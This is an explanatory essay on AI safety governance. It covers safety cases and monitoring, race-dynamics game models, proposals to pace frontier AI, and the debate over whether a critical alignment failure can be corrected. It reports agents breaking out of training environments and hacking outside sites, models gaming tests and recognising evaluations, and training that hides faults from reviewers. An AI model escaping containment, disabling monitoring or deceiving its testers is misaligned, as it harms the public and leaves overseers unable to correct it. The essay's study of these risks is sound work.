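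A simple argument that the training run is safe enough might be that the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, the isolated environment would contain an attempt, and monitoring would let staff stop an attempt that got out. If each of these protections fails one time in 100, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. If a single weakness can defeat both the isolation and the monitoring, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000.

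Shared weaknesses between safeguards are a realistic concern. According to Axios, the stored secrets that agents read on OpenAI's own systems in July included credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. A good safety case would have to explain why a model that escaped couldn't also disable the monitoring.

Writing the assumptions down also makes it easier to tell when they have failed. In late May, a team saw agents using the internet without permission, but no published rule required anyone to stop. In September, the same kind of observation contradicted a written assumption, so OpenAI had a clear reason to suspend the runs that relied on that assumption.

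The Chinese business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises the rest of OpenAI's guidelines, which the company said it was still putting into practice:

- A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
- The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
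- The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
- A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause all related runs.
- Staff keep records of the agents' work in a form that nobody can alter.
- OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

The veto makes it easier to stop a dangerous run but also causes more false alarms. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one will object 87.5% of the time, while a majority will object only 50% of the time. If each reviewer also wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, the veto will block 27% of sound runs, compared with about 3% under majority voting. In practice, the reviewers' judgements will be less independent than this because they read the same documents and work for the same company.

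These rules address several of the summer's failures. Under them, the 27 June alert could have triggered a review by people with authority to stop the run, and the leaders who handled the outage could have learned about the message board. However, the rules depend on staff recognising that an observation matters. The on-call staff responded to the June alert but reached the wrong conclusion, so an automatic pause for unanswered alerts would not have stopped that run.

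The guidelines also make the leader of a training run accountable for its safety case and include safety in performance reviews. This could help offset the rewards for finishing quickly, but it could also give a leader a reason to play down an incident, which makes the dissent report and the unalterable records more important.

### What outsiders can check

People doubted OpenAI's account from its first announcement. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said, "It was very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." Three days after the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date.

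Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so others in the industry could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He told Forlini that closely watching agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring".

刘 quotes internet users who responded to the pause by asking what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could see that its defences had improved. One wondered whether AI companies might start to cite safety when a training run had simply gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because the announcement and the delay would be the same in either case.

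OpenAI answered some of these doubts on 26 August by publishing its technical report, which includes embarrassing details such as the on-call staff's advice. A company interested only in publicity could have disclosed much less. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. But outsiders still can't rerun the Astra comparison, measure the monitoring costs or confirm that a run has stopped.

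Some evidence reaches the public without OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. In September, the evaluation organisation Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. State investigators may be able to obtain more evidence. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve documents. None of these sources regularly provides information about runs in which nothing has visibly gone wrong.

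Other companies' tests also got out of control. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models during safety tests in July. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the August announcement to call for ways to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections.

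## Why rivals test less, and proposals for a shared pace

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its rivals might not pause. Game theorists, who study choices that depend on what others choose, have built several models of this problem. In most of them, every developer would do better if all of them worked slowly and carefully, but each cuts its precautions because it expects its rivals to cut theirs.

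### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

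From then on, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. One team now considers lowering its safety by 0.01:

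- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, which here is simply *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster. That costs it 0.005.

A team gains more than it loses by cutting safety whenever *s* is above one half, so both teams keep cutting until they reach that level. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium), but each now has an expected payoff of ¼. With complete safety, each would still have won half the time, for an expected payoff of ½.

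For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(*e* × *n*), or complete safety if µ is at least *e* × *n*. When µ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

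| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each has less to lose by cutting safety. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning rarely suffers the consequences of its own low safety level, but a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would with fewer rivals. Enmity between teams also raises the risk because it makes winning more valuable.

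Knowing about capabilities can lead teams to take more risk. A team that knows it is weak expects that it would probably lose a careful race, so it cuts safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just under 0.2, and would have almost a 20% chance of success instead of none. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.3, where the second team could win only by giving up all safety. The average lead between two teams is one third, which is why the chance of disaster is two thirds.

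Adding competitors can make the race less dangerous. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. Under those conditions only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University study the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). They assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

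As more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose more than it gains by reaching AGI.

An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. Five equal firms are racing to build AGI. Success is worth 50 to the winner, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 100. Even for the winner, AGI is worth −10 on average (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100). Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, so staying in the race is worth −34 on average. Dropping out is worth −40 if the danger stays the same, so it is the better choice only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe below 34%. All five would be better off if nobody raced. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor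 speed over safety*, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" and proposes two remedies: liability for unsafe releases, and sharing the winner's prize. It argues that liability could help prevent even a disaster that would leave nobody to sue, because smaller accidents would have the same underlying cause, and penalties that deter careless releases would reduce both.

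In the Chicago model, competition does not always reduce safety. If one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its rivals slow down too. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. Giving every firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because they can increase both safety and speed, but more likely when the number of firms is above the critical number. Limits on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with only a few developers.

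### An experiment with human players

These models show what calculating players would do, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested real people. It recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose "Safe" and advanced one step, or "Unsafe", which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money. But the winner could lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

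The payoffs gave players a strong incentive to be a little reckless. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 each. A player who chose Unsafe once against such a rival would win the whole prize but run a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected payoff of 99. Choosing Unsafe in every round would reduce the expected payoff to 12.

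Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that they would be. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The finding in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis, in which the best predictor was the rival's last move. Among players who were level and had last chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

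The experiment is reasonable evidence that people copy a rival's risks. It can't show that rivalry itself made them reckless, because nobody played alone for comparison. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a failure at an AI company can harm the public.

### Where the models simplify

Real AI companies don't compete for a single prize. OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions of dollars in the second quarter of 2026, so the one in second place still had a large business. A company that can accept second place has lower enmity, and in the table above, halving the enmity between two teams that don't know either team's capability removes the danger entirely. The single-winner assumption would fit better if AI became good enough at AI research to give the leader a permanent lead.

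A precaution that delays the next release can still make a company faster over a year if it prevents a long interruption. Uber saved time by testing with one operator per car, then stopped all road tests for nine months after the fatal crash. OpenAI lost weeks of training to its pauses in 2026. Managers may still skip a precaution because it is certain to delay the release, while the accident it would prevent might never happen.

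*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies sometimes delay a release to learn from a rival's experience, and may even wait too long. A dangerous rush is more likely when being first brings a large advantage and when the companies' technologies are similar.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and firms can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. At levels in between, either pattern can persist, and a public agreement might be enough to move the firms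 from racing to keeping that pace, because each would slow down if it expected the other to.

Firms that care only about profit will slow down only if the danger is high. Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, keeping pace is better for the two firms together only when that risk exceeds about 10% a year. Below that, they would race even if they trusted each other completely, because they count their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else.

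*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The essay lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster. If winning alone is worth 100, sharing the market safely is worth 50, and a disaster is worth −300, a company gains by racing against a restrained rival only if the chance of disaster is below 12.5%. Much of the disagreement about whether companies could restrain themselves is therefore about how large the danger is.

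Knowledge has opposite effects in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues found that it increases the danger, because teams use it to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The second result is more relevant to companies that watch one another for years, many of which use AI models internally long before releasing them.

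*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a company to hurry: it is competing for a prize, it prefers earlier rewards, and other people bear part of the danger. The last two would apply even to a company with no rivals.

### What companies' own rules allow

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), already expressed concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In April 2025, the company added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall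 risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is fairly good for misuse but much weaker for accidents. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict refusals by OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But a rival's poorly controlled model doesn't make an OpenAI model less likely to break out of a test, and two poorly controlled models are more dangerous than one.

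If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them, even if the others each stayed slightly more careful. The clause resembles a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han used to model their results, in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Copying can also discourage a rival from cutting safeguards, because any advantage would be temporary, but only if the rival expects the response and cares about it.

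Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a promise to pause. The February 2026 version dropped the promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This contradicts the Chicago study, in which one firm's credible caution leads its rivals to slow down. There is little evidence about how rivals would actually respond, because no leading company has taken a long pause. Anthropic also benefited commercially from the change. Its explanation may be sincere, but a company that wanted to keep selling new models would have made the same decision.

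### The money at stake

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and Mills reports that they need steadily better models to justify those valuations.

A short delay can be affordable. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $515 million a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, four more weeks of testing would cost roughly $200 million in lost sales. But if 2% of its business permanently moved to a competitor during the wait, the company would lose more than another $200 million within five months. Fear of permanent losses can make a month of testing seem much more expensive than it is. An agreement that delayed everyone equally would remove most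 of that fear.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such an agreement on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he did not propose a halt to training. He spoke out then because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

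He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control. With current models, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
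2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and deal with the problem of checking compliance.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported two days later that heads of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had backed the idea. Fudenberg and Koh also mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing.

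*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord also supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026) described its terms less favourably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

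In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could take over its own development and pace progress at the most advanced companies. Amodei also described a "race to the top" in which good practices spread through competition. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In this example, safety brings a competitive advantage, which the simple race model excludes. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and Amodei acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather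 than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

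An agreed limit needs an agreed measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* pieces that actually followed, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that no model could go below without approved safeguards. An outside tester could measure perplexity quickly on unpublished text, without building difficult tasks or judging long answers.

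Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. The measure is also easy to game, because a developer under a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction and could probably train it to do worse on test text while keeping most of its useful skills.

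Kaplan's other, more serious objection was that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's investigators believe that rewards in this kind of training reinforced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. Companies could therefore obey the limit while relying more on a method that had already caused trouble.

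Other measures also have problems. A limit based on METR's time horizon would have been hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Using several measures together would make gaming harder, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

### Who benefits from a limit

A shared limit can protect the companies already in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that large US companies are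 warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

A uniform speed limit would favour the leader. If every company developed at half its former pace, a rival six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's current position, so the leader could sell the best model for longer. Rules that required expensive audits of every developer would also be hardest on small companies. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would avoid this burden on small companies but would still favour the leader.

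A limit could work even if companies act out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms with no concern for the public may still support common rules, because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. His study also finds that having fewer competitors can make the race safer. But with fewer companies, each has more power over prices and the rules themselves, which is a good reason for governments to set and enforce any limit. US competition law would also make it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to hold back their products.

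### Checking that everyone slows down

A company could agree to a limit and secretly break it. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that this possibility alone would weaken an agreement, since each company would worry about what the others were hiding. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by seeing internal models before the public does. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks.

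Bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, whereas AI evaluators currently depend on companies for access. Mills reports concern about close ties between evaluators and the industry, which share investors and funders. She also notes that companies now run thousands of partly independent agents, so it is very difficult to review the agents' work as it happens. An evaluator inside one company also can't show what happens at a competitor that has refused to take part.

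### The risk of losing the lead to China

Some people who accept these arguments still reject a slowdown because Chinese developers might not join it. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules that govern it. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months or more, partly because US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

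Without an agreement, the most time American companies can gain by slowing down, if they are not to fall behind, is the length of that lead. Suppose they are 12 months from a dangerous level of ability, and Chinese companies are six months behind and moving at the same speed. The Chinese companies would reach that level in 18 months. If the Americans slowed to two-thirds of their current speed, they would arrive at the same time, having gained six months for safety work. If they halved their speed, they would need 24 months and would arrive second. The time they could gain from their lead is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

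The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn from American models, a slower American pace would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer. Tighter export controls could also extend the lead. Amodei supports keeping the controls while seeking an agreement with China. But controls meant to keep a rival behind may make that rival less willing to cooperate. In the race model, they increase the leader's lead and possibly the enmity.

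Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, China would have its own reason to hold back once the danger was high enough, provided each country could see what the other was doing. The Star reports that President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The White House did agree to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help either government respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast companies in either country train new models.

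## The argument that the decisive error cannot be corrected

An agreement on pace would give AI developers more time to test and repair their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers could not repair one kind of error. If they build an AI that is able to kill everyone, and it turns out to have the wrong goals, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the first attempt at a task in which failure would prevent any further attempt.

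He published the argument in 2022 in a long list of reasons for pessimism, and returned to it in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The book is about superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, according to a review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The argument has five main premises:

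1. Companies will eventually build a superintelligence, because they are trying to and no law of physics prevents it.
2. Present training methods don't let them choose its goals reliably.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, so nobody could switch it off and repair it.
4. Developers can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to do this.
5. What they learn from weak AI won't carry over well enough to a superintelligence.

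Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* describes the book's central difficulty as a gap between "before and after". AI crosses the gap when it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, and a mistake after that is final.

A single try at building a safe superintelligence could succeed, but the chance is lower than with repeated tries. If each design has a 20% chance of working, a team that could try ten independent designs would have an 89% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Practice on weaker systems can raise the chance that a single try works, and much of the dispute is about how much.

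### Why the goals might be wrong

Developers shape a large AI model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers through training, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can read those numbers and tell what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants to succeed, much as a chess program protects its queen. The system may end up pursuing something its developers didn't intend, just as evolution favoured people who survived and had children but left them with a taste for ice cream.

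Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test difficult cases and make changes. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022), a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, suggests that animal breeding is a better comparison. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it. This comparison is more hopeful than evolution, but it doesn't settle what would happen at the level of ability that worries Yudkowsky.

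### Space probes and reactors

The book compares the task with three difficult kinds of engineering. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent, and here the opponent could be the AI itself.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) adds details from two NASA missions. One was the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had planned for later problems by letting it receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction.

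Developers can roll back a faulty model only if they still have a working way to replace it. OpenAI could restore the older GPT-4o in April 2025 because the faulty version did not interfere.

NASA lost the other probe, the $813 million Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months without gravity.

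These examples show how a fault can survive serious testing, but they don't show how likely AI projects are to fail. Yudkowsky says that careful engineers launch probes that succeed more often than not. He is much more pessimistic about AI because NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly, while AI developers understand little of what happens inside their models. If that is the main problem, better methods of examining models would weaken his argument more than further good test scores would.

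Kraus warns that comparisons can mislead, and offers the counterpoint that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas today's AI developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. This comparison was more reassuring in December 2025, when Kraus made it, than after AI models broke into several companies in 2026.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader says that at least two people had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode in the circumstances in which one later did, but that officials thought the technical repair too expensive and relied on written instructions instead. The control room didn't display a value that operators needed to follow those instructions. If this account is right, the Soviet nuclear industry already had the knowledge that could have prevented the disaster.

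### Whether an AI could make its failure permanent

In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could watch more capable ones for signs of malice. A rogue AI might also have to overcome opposition from billions of people and other AI agents.

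Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, people would have many chances to notice faults and limit what AI systems can do.

The argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and power companies, which have to decide whether to install a system. It is weaker for AI companies, which use new models internally first, as OpenAI was doing with the research model that led the Hugging Face break-in.

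Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that other AI agents would protect people. They argue that if developers can't control the goals of one superintelligence, they can't count on the goals of twenty, and the twenty might cooperate with one another. Yudkowsky adds that a plan to have AIs restrain each other would also have to work the first time. In the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, which suggests that agents won't always collude, but their refusal didn't stop the others.

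### Whether weaker systems give enough practice

Christiano agrees that there is a first critical try, and that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. But he thinks developers can learn from experiments and failures before that try.

He expects abilities to grow gradually, so developers can keep training and correcting their models. They would never have to apply a method developed on weak AI directly to a superintelligence. Before any AI could invent a decisive weapon, others would have done slightly less impressive things, because training favours models that show their abilities over models that hide them. Researchers can also deliberately create particular faults, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its trainers, and study them while the model is still weak. And AI can help with safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous,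 partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the last point. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is both useful enough to contribute and safe enough to use.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky asks whether experiments teach enough, and says critics have misread him as claiming that they teach nothing. France, for example, learned from the First World War and began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to slow a German attack for at least three days, but in 1940 the German army came through it and defeated France before the French could use what they had learned from the attack.

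Both men could be right, because practice can teach developers a great deal and still not be enough. Suppose a superintelligence poses 20 problems, any of which would be fatal if left unsolved. If practice gives developers a 95% chance of solving each one in advance, they have only a 36% chance of solving all 20 (0.95²⁰). To have a 90% chance overall, they would need about a 99.5% chance on each. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats the problems as independent. Christiano points out that developers who learn to detect deception could then see and study other faults that it had hidden.

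Several readers of the essay also concluded that the disagreement is a matter of degree. One noted that Yudkowsky's historical examples can't show how much knowledge will carry over from weak AI to strong AI. Another pointed out that Germany, too, had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked.

Kraus questions why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal. Yudkowsky answers that gradual change can also be too fast. He gives the example of the German army, which crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between battalions.

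OpenAI's case for gradual release is a practical version of Christiano's reply. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that releasing a series of stronger systems gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are lower. For example, users exposed the GPT-4o update's flattery within days. But users mainly discover faults that appear in ordinary conversations, and they learn much less about what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape human control.

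Christiano also worries that because companies can build valuable products without solving the deeper problem, their failures may not force them to solve it in time. He therefore thinks the critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not for science. If the reader's account of Chernobyl is right, it was the same kind of failure.

### How the cycle can break before then

Wentworth (2022) starts *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* with a point both sides could accept. If developers can see and repair an AI's faults, humanity will probably survive. Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases where this cycle fails.

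In one familiar case of this kind, an AI's abilities could jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first system after the jump right. In another, a model could behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks simpler failures may be more likely, including repairs that only hide the fault.

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers change their code so that it fails silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have the same trouble as before. He argues that training on human feedback can have a similar effect, because it rewards a model for answers that look good to reviewers.

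Suppose a model gives 100 faulty answers in every 10,000, of which 80 have obvious faults and 20 have subtle ones. Reviewers catch every obvious fault but only one in ten subtle faults. Training fixes 36 of the obvious faults, turns another 36 into subtle ones, and leaves 8 unchanged.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle faults | 20 | 56 |
| All faults | 100 | 64 |
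| Faults reviewers catch | 82 | 13.6 |

The reviewers would report an 83% improvement, although the faults had fallen by only 36%. The training did some good, as Wentworth accepts it can, but it also left the team with less reason to keep looking. One defence is a check that developers never use for training, such as a slow review by experts. If the ordinary scores improve much more than the results of that check, the training has probably hidden some of the faults.

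Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and shares the plans. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily become a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. Engines ran more smoothly on it and would have passed a laboratory test, but its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

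Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that it survived because wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century abilities. His argument therefore depends on AI becoming powerful enough to make a hidden fault fatal.

### When a model recognises the test

A deceptive model is especially hard to catch if it can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly learn to recognise evaluations, so testers are unsure how the models would behave in ordinary use. He warned that models that game their tests could lead to "full-blown AI doom scenarios in the future" if nobody fixes the problem.

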